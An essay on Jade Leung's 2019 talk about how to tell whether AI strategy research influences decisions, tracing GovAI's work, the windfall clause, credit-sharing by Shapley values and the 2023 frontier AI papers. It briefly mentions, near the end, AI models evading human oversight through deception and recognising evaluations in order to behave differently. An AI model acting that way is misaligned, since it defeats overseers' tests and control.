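# Jade Leung's 2019 talk "How can we see the impact of AI strategy research?"

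## The speaker, the conference and AI strategy research in 2019

Jade Leung gave the talk "How can we see the impact of AI strategy research?" in 2019 at EA Global, a conference series for people in the effective altruism movement. She was then Head of Research and Partnerships at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group at the University of Oxford. AI strategy research is the study of how humanity can best handle the arrival of advanced AI. Its researchers hope to inform and influence decision-makers, meaning anyone whose choices change how AI is developed or used, such as ministers, officials, company heads and leading researchers. The question in the talk's title is awkward for the field because a study can be careful and widely read without changing any decision.

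### The conference

Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs EA Global, which offers talks, workshops and a lot of networking over two or three days, for anything from several hundred to over a thousand people. People must apply to attend, and on the Centre's *EA Global* (2019) page the organisers ask for applicants who already know the movement's main ideas, singling out those "actively seeking work focused on high-priority global issues". This audience had a practical interest in Leung's question, because some of them were choosing careers and AI strategy research was among the options.

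The 2019 London conference ran from 18 to 20 October at The Brewery, according to the organisers' announcement, *Applications for EA Global* (2019). However, *GovAI Annual Report 2019*, by Allan Dafoe, then GovAI's director, lists Leung's talk under EA Global San Francisco, which ran from 21 to 23 June. The report also mentions a London talk by a colleague, Ben Garfinkel, so Dafoe does not seem to have used one city's name for the whole series. Leung may therefore have given her talk in San Francisco in June, not in London in October. The organisers sought much the same audience for both events.

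### AI strategy research and its bottleneck

Stein-Perlman's *Framing AI strategy* (2023) defines strategy as research that informs interventions towards a particular goal, which in AI strategy is for the development of AI to go well. AI governance overlaps with AI strategy and covers both the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. A strategy researcher might ask how likely the United States and China are to race each other to advanced AI, while someone working on governance might ask which treaty or agency could slow such a race. The same people often did both kinds of work.

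In February 2019, Leung asked a Cambridge audience whether they would rather the US government, Google, the Chinese government or the Chinese technology company Baidu had human-level AI. Leung (2019) pointed out in *Who do we want to control human-level AI?* that anyone trying to predict where AI is heading has to understand the goals, abilities and constraints of these governments and firms. In *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, a workshop at the 2018 conference, Leung and Baum asked what national governments and bodies such as the United Nations could be expected to do as AI grew more powerful.

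A third question was whether AI researchers should publish their work openly. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe addressed it in a paper that Dafoe summarises in the annual report. In computer security, publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, who can then fix it, and people in AI had applied that conclusion to their own field. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that people could not assume the same was true of AI, and offered a framework for working out when a publication helps attackers more than defenders.

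Questions like these depend on one another. The right policy on publishing depends on who is likely to misuse the results, which depends on who is ahead, which depends in turn on how openly people publish. In a 2017 post for would-be entrants, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Carrick Flynn argued that this interdependence was holding up the entire field. Flynn handled recruitment and managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford institute that housed GovAI. Flynn wrote the post in a personal capacity and thanked Leung, among others, for comments on a draft.

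Flynn coined the phrase "disentanglement research" for work on problems whose basic concepts, questions and methods nobody has yet settled. The researcher breaks such a problem into smaller questions that an economist, a lawyer or a China specialist can study by ordinary methods. Their answers should then give the field a strategic direction, which should lead to concrete policy recommendations. Flynn thought that large numbers of people could usefully work on getting policies adopted only after those recommendations existed. Few people could do the disentangling, and the only way Flynn knew to identify them in advance was to check whether they had done it before. Flynn's model of such a researcher was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led FHI.

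Flynn held that nobody yet knew whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, whether a country should found a national AI laboratory, or whether developers should be strictly liable for AI accidents, meaning liable without proof of fault. Flynn also argued that a wrong answer would be hard to reverse, since legislators seldom pass the exact opposite of a law they have just passed, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. Flynn therefore advised most newcomers to build their skills, find positions of influence and wait for clearer advice.

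One weakness in that reasoning is that officials do not always wait for researchers, and if early choices are hard to reverse, so are the ones officials make in the meantime. A reader who commented on *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* raised another problem. The idea of disentanglement research itself seemed to need disentangling, because so much depended on it and so little was known about how to recognise a talent for it. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", so it is best read as a record of how one well-placed insider saw the field in 2017.

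If Flynn was right that the field's most valuable early product was a better set of questions, the impact Leung asked about may be very hard to trace. Other people have to answer those questions, and still others have to turn the answers into proposals, before a minister sees any result.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI

GovAI was one of the main places where people did this work. Dafoe explains in *GovAI Annual Report 2018* that the group took the name "Center for the Governance of AI" in 2018 partly to signal its growth. It had five full-time researchers then, and a year later it had a core team of seven, plus sixteen affiliates and collaborators. Its money came largely from philanthropic funders, mainly the Open Philanthropy Project.

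According to its *About us* page, GovAI aimed to do foundational research on neglected problems of AI governance and to advise decision-makers on the results. The centre concentrated on the politics of "transformative AI", its term for systems whose long-term effects might be as profound as those of the industrial revolution.

For the second task, Dafoe spoke in 2018 at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and team members joined working groups of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits. In 2019 Helen Toner and the GovAI researcher Jeffrey Ding testified to the US Congress about AI in China. The same year Peter Cihon of GovAI led a joint submission to the US government, which had asked for views on its role in setting technical standards for AI. The other signatories were two university centres, at Berkeley and Cambridge,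 and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies.

Such occasions gave GovAI a hearing, but they do not show that any official chose differently afterwards. In his annual reports, Dafoe counts publications, appearances and press coverage, such as the more than fifty news outlets that featured a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. A small research group can easily count these things, but they do not measure whether officials' decisions changed.

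GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became a non-profit. Dafoe moved from director to president, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which organises EA Global, became its fiscal sponsor, meaning that it took on GovAI's legal and financial administration. In its review of that year, GovAI reported raising $3.8 million and said that a particularly significant result of the move was greater flexibility in hiring, fundraising and running programmes. It planned to use some of that freedom to "help bridge the gap between AI governance research and policy", a gap that Leung's former colleagues still saw two years after her talk.

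### Leung's research and the case for company leadership

Leung joined GovAI's staff in 2018 as one of two project managers. According to her GovAI profile page, *Jade Leung*, she helped found and lead the centre. By early 2019 she was Head of Research and Partnerships. She studied strategic general purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy and also matter to the power of states. She wanted to know which conditions lead to cooperation over these technologies and which lead to conflict, according to her July interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019).

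She completed her doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, the same year. In it, she traced how control over three earlier technologies (aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography) shifted between actors as each matured, and asked what those histories suggest about AI. This matters to people who want to influence AI because advice to a government is wasted if companies make the decision, and who makes it may change before the advice arrives.

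In a talk at EA Global in 2018, Leung had already argued that companies should lead AI governance in the early years of AI. The published transcript, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019), defines governance as the norms, processes and institutions that steer a set of actors towards solving a collective action problem on a global or transnational scale. A collective action problem is one in which everybody would gain from cooperating but each party has reason to leave the effort to others. Leung's case was that states are ill-equipped to lead while a system of AI governance is taking shape, that private AI laboratories are better placed, and that those laboratories have, or can be given, incentives to lead in a way that benefits society.

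Leung accepted the usual case for states: they alone can legislate, and they have political legitimacy and a mandate to provide public goods. But she argued that legislators write rules as if a technology stood still, so the rules quickly become outdated. Few governments had the in-house expertise to judge where AI was going, and Leung expected them either to restrict AI early out of fear or to do too little too late. Governments also have no authority beyond their borders. Leading AI companies, by contrast, see developments as they happen and already operate in many countries.

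Her argument for the third proposition assumes only that companies look after their profits. A firm that ignores governance may end up with costly regulation, so it has reason to act first and do roughly what a public-spirited regulator would want. Public opinion also gives companies reason to do this. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all recently faced protests from employees and the public over their uses of AI, and had responded. Companies also need functioning markets and a stable society as much as anyone does.

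She also had precedents. Firms that make DNA to order voluntarily began screening orders for malicious uses, and a couple of years later screening became US policy. Companies such as IBM did the early work on strong encryption products, and much of it became American standards and then spread around the world.

The precedents show that companies can lead, but they are weaker evidence that companies will do so when it requires a large sacrifice. A DNA firm that screens its orders can go on selling its main product, whereas a laboratory worried about an advanced AI system might have to delay or abandon it. This is the argument's weakest point, since a company can have a real incentive to behave well and a stronger one to get ahead of its rivals. The appeal to a stable society does not settle the matter, because a laboratory that slows down bears the loss alone and shares the benefit with everyone,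 including its competitors. This is a collective action problem, the kind of problem that governance exists to solve under Leung's definition.

The first and third propositions are also in some tension. Companies are assumed to behave well partly because they fear regulation, but regulators are assumed to be slow and poorly informed. A firm may well fear such a regulator, but that fear gives it as much reason to lobby against rules as to prepare for good ones.

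Leung saw part of this herself, saying in the talk that private incentives can diverge from the public good, that companies cannot pass laws, and that outside organisations are often needed to check whether firms keep their promises. She wanted a system led by the private sector but publicly accountable. When a questioner raised the different choices Google and Microsoft had made about selling AI to the government, Leung replied that some companies plausibly care a lot about safety and ethics while others do not, "and they can get away with it". If so, public opinion mainly constrains the firms that the public is watching.

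Leung limited her claim about states to the formative stage of AI governance, and that stage did not last. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a comprehensive law on AI. Governments also proved able to gain the technical knowledge they lacked, and Leung helped the UK government do so. After leading governance work at OpenAI, she became both the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and Chief Technology Officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in setting up the institute and with helping to build its technical research capability. She left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026. She is now the institute's Vice-Chair and Security Advisor to the government's AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship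 at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

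## What Leung said about how research reaches decision-makers

In a July 2019 interview with Lucas Perry, who hosted a podcast for the Future of Life Institute, Leung explained how she expected research to influence decisions. The interview came out a month after the San Francisco conference and three months before the London one. It is directly relevant to the question in her talk's title, but it is not a record of what she said at the conference. Stein-Perlman refers readers to the talk on making plans for particular actors and on spreading ideas, but does not summarise it. Leung discussed both subjects with Perry.

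### Working back from a decision

Perry had trouble seeing how anyone could influence things as large as norms and institutions, and compared the task to modelling all of human civilisation. Leung sympathised. She made the problem smaller by asking who is making decisions now, or will be in the near to medium future, then picking the decisions worth influencing and working backwards to the research. When she considered what GovAI should work on, she wanted a "story of how I expect this research to influence a decision". Such a story is a theory of impact, which sets out the steps by which a piece of research is expected to change the world.

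Leung divided decision-makers roughly into people who build and deploy AI, such as firms and laboratories, and people who shape the conditions the first group works under through law, markets or the culture of research. She used a single firm as an example. If its priorities seem wrong, a researcher can try to change them. If they seem sound, a researcher can suggest better ways to pursue them, such as coordinating more with other developers or thinking harder about how openly to publish. Leung did not say which was easier, but the second looks more promising for an outsider because nobody at the firm has to change their mind about its priorities.

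Stein-Perlman describes a similar method in the passage that refers to her talk. The planner identifies actors who might be open to influence, then asks what options they have, which are best, what the actors stand to gain or lose, and how to get them to choose well. The planner can also start from an important decision and look for ways to affect it. The result is a plan or, more ambitiously, a "playbook" with different plans for different states of the world. Stein-Perlman judges a plan by how much trying to carry it out would improve important decisions.

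The method requires researchers to identify the decision in advance, and Leung warned that relying on it alone would miss a lot of valuable work. Much of GovAI's work was descriptive. Some of its researchers studied how much computing power, algorithms and talent each contribute to progress in AI, and who controls them. Others surveyed Americans about which AI risks mattered most and which institutions they trusted to manage AI, because governance needs public legitimacy. Leung could not say which decision a study of AI's inputs would influence, but she expected a better understanding of the basics to improve other work in several areas.

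This is a reasonable exception, but it weakens the test. Leung did not explain how to tell useful background research from research that nobody will use, and almost any project can be defended as background. Under a stricter rule, researchers doing a descriptive project would have to name the later research that needs it. GovAI's work on inputs could meet that rule, because Leung and her colleagues were also studying how the US government might take control of AI research, for instance by seizing patents, restricting publications or limiting investment. Nobody can judge those powers without knowing who holds the inputs.

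Another limit of working backwards is that nobody may have thought of the best action for a decision-maker. Stein-Perlman therefore suggests also starting from what an actor is able to do. The aim is to find "affordances", meaning actions that the actor would be happy to take but would not think of alone. Finding them requires understanding closely how the actor thinks while keeping enough distance to notice its blind spots. The post lists dozens of things that states and AI laboratories can do. For example, a state can fund research, nationalise a company or negotiate a treaty, and a laboratory can open itself to an outside auditor or merge with a rival. Stein-Perlman admits that such lists have a drawback, since a truly new idea will not be among the things an actor already does.

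### Influencing companies

Leung mainly hoped companies would adopt a norm that developers are responsible for AI's effects in proportion to their power to shape it. She thought this norm was fairly obvious, but that the private sector was far from following it. If a company accepted the norm, researchers could advise it on specific internal policies, such as which research to fund, how to divide resources between safety and capabilities, and what to publish.

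Perry asked how anyone could get a profit-maximising company to accept it. Leung conceded that society does not have a great record of changing how industries work, but saw several sources of pressure. The threat of regulation, which her 2018 talk had also relied on, has often been enough to make companies improve. Consumers have forced some industries to adopt environmental standards, though this took a long time because so many people had to act together. Employees and researchers can probably apply pressure more efficiently because their employer needs them. Leung also thought that the founders and leaders of the main AI laboratories sounded genuinely committed to safety and the common good. She called this helpful but said relying on it was "not a very robust strategy".

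These pressures add steps between research and a decision. A study of the risks of open publication might convince an engineer, who then has to convince a manager, who has to accept that a rival may publish first. The manager may not accept this, even if the research is right and persuasive.

The most concrete proposal Leung described was the windfall clause, a voluntary promise that GovAI wanted AI developers to consider. A company would sign before knowing whether it would ever build advanced AI. If its profits later passed an extremely high threshold, it would have to distribute them for the benefit of humanity under a scheme agreed in advance. The money could go to people who had lost their jobs to AI, the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, or a universal basic income.

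Leung did not discuss enforcement, which seems to be where the plan is most likely to fail. A company risks little by signing while the threshold is remote, but one that passed it would have an enormous sum at stake and perhaps more power than anyone trying to enforce the clause. Leung also had a more modest aim for the clause, which was to start a conversation about what developers owe the rest of the world. It could do that even if no company signed, although the effect would be much harder to detect than a signature.

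She also wanted people to give companies more credit when they at least appeared to be moving in the right direction, because a well-meaning executive has little to gain from trying if critics dismiss every initiative as "ethics washing". At the same time, she wanted public institutions and civil society groups to watch for companies that said one thing and did another. Leung presented praise and scrutiny as complementary, but they can conflict. Praising companies for how they appear rewards those that are best at looking good, and the critics who complain of ethics washing may be the same people who check what companies actually do.

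### Influencing governments, and when to try

In her 2018 talk, Leung had argued that companies should lead AI governance in its early years. She told Perry that states would probably become much more involved very soon, and that companies governing themselves would ultimately not be enough. Even so, GovAI did very little policy advocacy. Leung's reason followed from her method. She thought people should be fairly sure which decisions would be good before trying to influence them, and she did not think the field was that sure. She also thought, as Flynn had in 2017, that mistakes in laws and institutions would be hard to undo.

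Leung had a "strong intuition" that it was not quite time for specific policies, and that governments should prepare to make them well later. They needed more technical expertise and better relationships with researchers and companies. Silicon Valley and Washington had such an adversarial relationship that they lacked a shared understanding of AI's capabilities or risks. Her view of the timing evidently changed, since her GovAI profile now features *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper about managing the dangers of highly capable models.

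Perry objected that the technology was coming anyway. Leung largely agreed, saying that somebody would govern AI whether or not careful researchers took part. She suspected people in her field undervalued existing policy discussions, partly because they prized caution and partly because such discussions are slow and frustrating. Researchers spent much more effort on private laboratories. This made sense given that the laboratories were building the technology, but Leung thought researchers also preferred them because the people there were familiar and like-minded. She was unsure what to do about it. She did not want everyone to join the United Nations' discussions of AI, for example, where she saw "a lot of noise and very little signal".

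Leung's best example of governance going ahead regardless was the US Department of Commerce's announcement that it was exploring export controls on emerging technologies, including some relevant to AI. Export controls had worked fairly well for weapons and other physical goods, but less well for cryptography, which is largely software and crosses borders easily. She doubted that controls on AI would achieve what the government wanted, and worried that they could help split the world into rival economic blocs.

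The example also weakens her case for waiting, although she did not say so. Leung had studied the history of cryptography and had a specific warning for officials about a policy they were considering. She did not need a complete theory of good AI governance to give it. A researcher can be cautious about recommending new laws and still tell a government that it is about to repeat a mistake, and staying silent in that situation can also do harm.

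Leung also found in her historical research that the main spur to substantial regulation had been some large and usually bad event, which sharply raised public fear and pushed the government to act. She considered this a poor way to produce well-thought-out rules. If AI follows the same pattern, the need for specific policies may arise suddenly, and officials will have to use whatever proposals exist. Researchers who wait until they feel confident could be too late to influence the decision.

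Leung suggested choosing which current debates to join by how high the stakes were, rather than by whether an issue was short-term or long-term. She looked for existing problems that would become more serious as AI advanced. One was automation, because today's job losses could grow into a transformation of the whole labour market. Another was privacy, an example of a basic value that societies might gradually give up for efficiency or central control. Early rules on such issues are likely to persist, and researchers who take part can learn how to handle the more serious versions later.

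Perry raised the campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Leung said that she had not followed the issue closely and that GovAI had no position on it, mainly because it lacked time and other well-intentioned people were already involved. But she saw a decent case for doing more, because the negotiations might produce some of the first international norms on AI and observers could learn how states weigh military advantage against safety.

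Leung also favoured encouraging sensible people who shared the field's values to work their way into influential government posts. She wanted them to start early because influence takes years to build. An official who already understands the research does not need an outsider to explain it. However, the effect of any particular study is then harder to isolate, because that official might have made the same choice without it.

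### Memes and frames

Leung also hoped to improve the ideas, which she called memes, that decision-makers absorb from the people around them. She wanted researchers to counter two of them: that the United States and China are in an AI race, and that safety inevitably comes at the expense of performance. She thought neither was conclusively true and both could lead to bad decisions. An executive who believes the second will conclude that investing in safety means giving up a competitive advantage. One of the memes she preferred was that governance does not have to mean government or regulation. Many firms were so afraid of regulation that they avoided the subject of governance altogether.

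Stein-Perlman names her talk as a source on this subject too, but remarks that there seem to be no great sources. In the post, a good meme is one that is practical to spread and would improve decisions if the right people accepted it. Such a meme can be a factual claim, a sense that a certain project is shameful, or just a habit of paying more attention to something.

Stein-Perlman discusses memes together with frames. A frame is a way of describing an issue that shapes what people notice and how they interpret it. A minister who sees AI as a national security issue will probably ask how far ahead China is, while one who sees it as a racism issue will probably ask whom an algorithm treats unfairly. The two could draw different lessons from the same report. Researchers who want to influence a decision may therefore need to change the frame before their findings seem relevant.

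Leung thought that good ideas do not necessarily spread. Complicated or counterintuitive ones were at a disadvantage, as were those that set one value against another, such as loyalty to one's country against concern for all of humanity. She had noticed more people accepting that a good AI developer thinks about safety, and they readily agreed that they did not want to build a machine that would kill them while fetching coffee. But the idea had become popular partly by leaving out what she considered most important, the scale of the risks, and it did little to get people talking about that.

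The race meme is harder to deal with because Leung partly believed it. She told Perry that many AI risks exist because powerful countries and firms are competing over the technology, which pushes them to take bigger risks and neglect the common good. Stein-Perlman also lists the idea that powerful actors have an incentive to race as one that may be harmful to spread. Yet researchers can hardly warn a government about the dangers of a race without suggesting that there is, or soon could be, a race to win. An official might take the warning as a reason to cooperate with China or to speed up, and the researchers have little control over which.

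## Telling whether research changed a decision

In September 2020, about a year after Leung's talk, GovAI's director published a general account of how research affects decisions. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) divides the process into two stages. Researchers first create assets, and later someone facing an important decision, such as a chief executive, a diplomat or a head of state, uses them to decide better. These assets include things that can be written down, like a technical solution or a strategic insight, as well as things that can't, like a shared perception of the risks or competent advisers whom powerful people already trust.

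Dafoe contrasts two views of which assets matter most. On the "product model", funders pay mainly for written answers to specific questions, much as they paid for COVID-19 research to get a vaccine. On the "field-building model", most of the value lies in the work's effects on researchers and their field. Researchers become more competent, gain authority and connections, and train junior colleagues who move into useful posts. Dafoe prefers the second model and estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from something other than the written product.

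The main argument is that nobody can write the right plan years ahead. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. But when governments tried to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, bargaining between Washington and Moscow, and the quirks of a few officials. A plan written in 1913 would have been little use by 1945, but experts with access to the people in charge could adapt what they knew.

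The 80% figure is Dafoe's judgement, and he led an organisation that trained researchers. If he is roughly right, counting citations captures only about a fifth of the effect. The model also makes failure hard to recognise, because anyone defending a paper that changed nothing can always say its author learned a lot. Dafoe partly guards against this by advising researchers to aim for good products anyway, since the other benefits tend to come from doing good work. He adds that the product matters more once a problem becomes urgent and somebody needs a written solution.

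In the talk *How social science research can inform AI governance*, GovAI researcher Zhang described helping to write a submission to the European Commission. The team first asked Commission staff what concerned them. The staff worried about an AI arms race but did not want to use that language, and they also cared about human rights and privacy, so the team tried to balance these concerns in its recommendations. Tailoring recommendations in this way is sensible for researchers who want a hearing, but it makes their influence harder to trace, because nobody can later recognise their ideas by the wording if they used an official's own vocabulary.

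In *Fireside Chat*, Markus Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel were less sure that the field had much to translate. Anderljung hoped that within a few years GovAI could give "somewhat solid" advice to a company that asked what it should publish or how to hold itself to its own principles, but he did not think it could yet. Garfinkel found it strange how few people were studying how work on AI safety and governance might have any influence.

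### Dividing the credit

Even with a complete record of who read what, it would be hard to say how much a given paper mattered. In an invented example, two research groups each publish a paper showing that certain AI models could help people make weapons. Either paper alone would persuade the legislature to require safety tests, and the resulting law produces 100 units of benefit.

A paper's counterfactual effect is the value of the world with the paper minus the value of the world without it. This measure can miss the effect of two papers if either alone would have brought about the same law, worth 100. Without the first paper, the second would still have brought about the law, so the first has an effect of 100 − 100 = 0. The same is true of the second. But without either paper there would be no law, so their combined effect is 100.

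In October 2019, the month of the London conference, Sempere pointed out in *Shapley values* that Newton and Leibniz pose the same problem. Each invented calculus and would have done so without the other, so neither had any counterfactual effect. Sempere proposed sharing out credit using the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A contributor's Shapley value is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

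| Order of arrival | First paper adds | Second paper adds |
|---|---|---|
| First paper, then second | 100 | 0 |
| Second paper, then first | 0 | 100 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 50 |

The shares always add up to the total, whereas counterfactual effects often add up to more or less. In its review of 2021, GovAI reported that a paper by Dafoe and others on cooperative AI had led to a $15 million foundation. Suppose that the paper, the donor and the foundation's organisers were all indispensable. Each would then have a counterfactual effect of $15 million, and the three effects would add up to $45 million. Each one's Shapley value would be $5 million. The list of contributors is itself debatable, since Dafoe was also a founder of the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him.

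The method is hard to apply because it requires a value for every combination of contributors, and twenty contributors have more than a million combinations. For a law, nearly all of those values would be guesses. The shares also depend on who counts as one contributor. In Sempere's example of a vaccination campaign, a charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies.

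The Shapley value is useful for judging a record fairly after the event, but a funder choosing the next grant still has to ask what will happen without it. For that funder, Sempere goes too far in concluding that people should try to maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual effect. In the invented example, once the first paper has persuaded the legislature, the second adds nothing, although its Shapley value is still 50. If the law had required both papers, each would again have a Shapley value of 50, but once the first existed, funding the second would add the full 100.

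### Two papers on frontier AI

In 2023, Leung co-wrote two papers with recommendations specific enough to look for in later laws. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) proposed that developers test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities, such as exploiting software flaws or helping to build weapons, and for any tendency to use those capabilities harmfully. The paper opens with a diagram of its theory of change, in which test results inform risk assessments, and those assessments inform decisions about training, releasing and securing the model, and about what to tell outsiders.

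In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) argued that self-regulation was a first step but would probably not be enough, a different emphasis from Leung's 2018 case for company leadership. The paper defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. It called for safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report to regulators, and a means of enforcement, possibly licences.

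Seven people, including Leung, worked on both papers, which each recommended testing models for dangerous capabilities and letting outside experts examine them. If one paper had never appeared, many of the same readers would have found much of the same advice in the other, so the invented example is fairly close to the real case.

Some decision-makers encountered the July paper. In its annual report for 2023, GovAI (2024) notes that expert witnesses cited it to the US House and Senate, and that an interim international scientific report on AI safety also cited it. The Senate witness was Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher. Because he had co-written the May paper, his citation is weak evidence that the July paper persuaded anyone outside the authors' circle.

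Citations in other research papers can be even weaker evidence. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, cites the July paper, which Schuett and Anderljung also co-wrote. The citation is in a footnote close to one that lists British, European and American official documents, so a reader could mistake the July paper for part of the same body of rules.

The best evidence of influence is the wording of President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank with which Anderljung was also affiliated, reproduced the order's definition of the models it covers. The definition lists three dangers: making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Less than four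 months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had given four examples of dangerous capabilities. Three correspond to the order's list, and one of these reads "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The fourth, personalised disinformation, is not on the order's list.

Most people who worry about AI and national security would mention weapons and cyberattacks, so those two matches prove little. The phrase about deception is distinctive enough that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Whoever drafted the official text had probably read the paper, or the phrase in both texts came from an earlier source. The match is good evidence that the research affected the official wording, but it does not establish that the research affected the decision to regulate, because the drafters could have already made that decision and then looked for a convenient list.

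The order's requirements also resemble the papers' advice. According to the law firm Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), developers had to report to the federal government on their models and on red-teaming, which is structured testing to find a system's flaws. The Secretary of Energy had 270 days to develop and carry out a plan for tools to evaluate models. However, Shevlane and colleagues had written that work on such evaluations was already under way, and they had compared the evaluations to the tests that regulators rely on for food, drugs and aircraft. Officials could have thought of testing by making the same comparison themselves.

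The term "frontier AI" spread faster in Britain than the July paper's definition of it. The government used the term in documents for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Wiggin's *UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publishes paper on Emerging Processes*, a law firm's summary, gives the official meaning as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. That definition does not mention danger. It is closer to the May paper's loose definition, which also compares a model with the most capable existing ones, but the similarity may be a coincidence because this is an obvious way to define a frontier.

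The expert reviewers of *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the May paper, and Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the July one. They could have passed on the papers' ideas directly, but the reviewers only commented on the document, and it did not represent government policy.

Dates can rule out some apparent successes. In its report for 2023, GovAI mentions a paper on requiring providers of computing power to check who their customers are, and adds that the US government was exploring such measures. The official document that GovAI links to dates from January 2021, before the paper came out. GovAI does not claim to have given officials the idea, but a hurried reader could assume it did.

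Any claim about what would have happened without the two papers is a judgement. Garfinkel, by then GovAI's director, wrote in the same report that policymakers had "quite abruptly" awakened to AI's potential in 2023, and that concrete policy proposals were in short supply. Neither paper caused that awakening, so governments would probably have acted anyway. But the shortage of proposals makes it plausible that the papers influenced what governments did. Leung had found in her historical research that a shock often precedes regulation, and officials who suddenly want proposals are likely to use whatever exists. The papers may have led to somewhat earlier rules, or to rules more focused on dangerous capabilities.

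Any effect on American policy was fragile. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed. In June 2026 he signed a new order that creates a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new order's oversight as voluntary, with no formal licensing and no required advance approval. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that the order sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

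The 2026 order keeps the idea of testing the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, but it focuses on cyberattacks and makes the testing voluntary. A researcher at IAPS, another think tank, argued that the government should also consider other capabilities relevant to national security. By 2026 "frontier" was an ordinary word in AI policy, so its use in the order shows only that the order resembles the 2023 papers, not that they influenced it. The same caution applies to the new legal requirements for AI companies in California, New York and the European Union.

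It is also unclear whether the papers' influence was good. If the tests work, they give governments useful information they would otherwise lack. But Shevlane and colleagues list, among the dangerous capabilities, a model's ability to tell when someone is evaluating it and to behave differently. An official who trusts a test that a model can recognise may be worse off than one who knows the model is untested. Several people who wrote the July paper worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. This is relevant even though the paper warns against overregulation and calls for wider discussion, because licensing can protect established firms from competitors.

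### Researchers who became decision-makers

If Dafoe is right about field-building, the movement of people should matter more than either paper, and GovAI's researchers have moved into many influential positions. Leung co-wrote two papers that called for outside experts to test AI models, then went on to help run a public institute that tests them, where she could act on either paper without citing it. Dafoe became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Anderljung was seconded to the UK Cabinet Office and later served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's Code of Practice, which details how companies can meet the AI Act's obligations for the most powerful general-purpose models.

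GovAI has also lent staff to the UK's science and technology department, the AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, according to its annual report for 2024 (GovAI 2025). These moves are much stronger evidence than a citation that research reached decision-makers. A vice-chair who helps draft a code has influence over its contents, even if outsiders can't tell which sentences would have been different with someone else in the role.

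GovAI has tried to measure the effect of its three-month fellowships, which bring newcomers into the field. In a 2024 survey, the average former fellow estimated that the programme had advanced their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. GovAI (2026) reports that about 60% of former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison group. People who enjoyed a fellowship may overestimate what it did for them, and those whose careers went well may be more likely to answer a survey. Selection is a bigger problem, because the people chosen probably had good prospects already. In 2024 GovAI received 9,700 applications and hosted 36 fellows. GovAI could learn more by comparing the fellows' careers with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

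The problem of assigning credit also arises when an alumnus gets a government job. Sempere gives the example of a post worth 100 units with several equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. No single applicant has any counterfactual effect, because another would do the job just as well. With three applicants, the Shapley value gives the employer 75 units and each applicant about 8. Training one more suitable candidate adds little in that situation. It adds far more if suitable candidates are scarce, and Garfinkel's reports describe governments as struggling to hire the experts they need. The value of GovAI's placements therefore depends on how good the next candidate would have been, which an employer may know but GovAI usually will not.

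The benefit is also harder to judge when people join AI companies. GovAI counts jobs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among its successes. But the number of placements would be the same whether a former GovAI researcher persuaded a company to delay a risky model or helped it look responsible while it carried on as before.

### The windfall clause

GovAI lists both the July paper and its former researchers' careers among its achievements, so those cases may give too favourable a picture. The windfall clause, which Leung described in 2019 as a promise by AI companies to share extreme profits, is a useful check. It had a clear theory of impact, in which researchers would develop the proposal and companies would sign it. Zhang praised the report on it as an inventive use of economic history and legal analysis, so the quality of the research does not seem to have been the obstacle.

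The clause attracted attention among effective altruists, who heard about it from Zhang and others, but there is much less evidence that it changed what companies did. GovAI does not mention it in its accounts of its policy work for 2023, 2024 or 2025, although these include achievements as modest as a round-table discussion. If a major AI developer had signed, GovAI would have had good reason to announce it. The omission is not proof, since a company could have adopted a similar policy under another name, but it suggests that the proposal has not had its intended effect.

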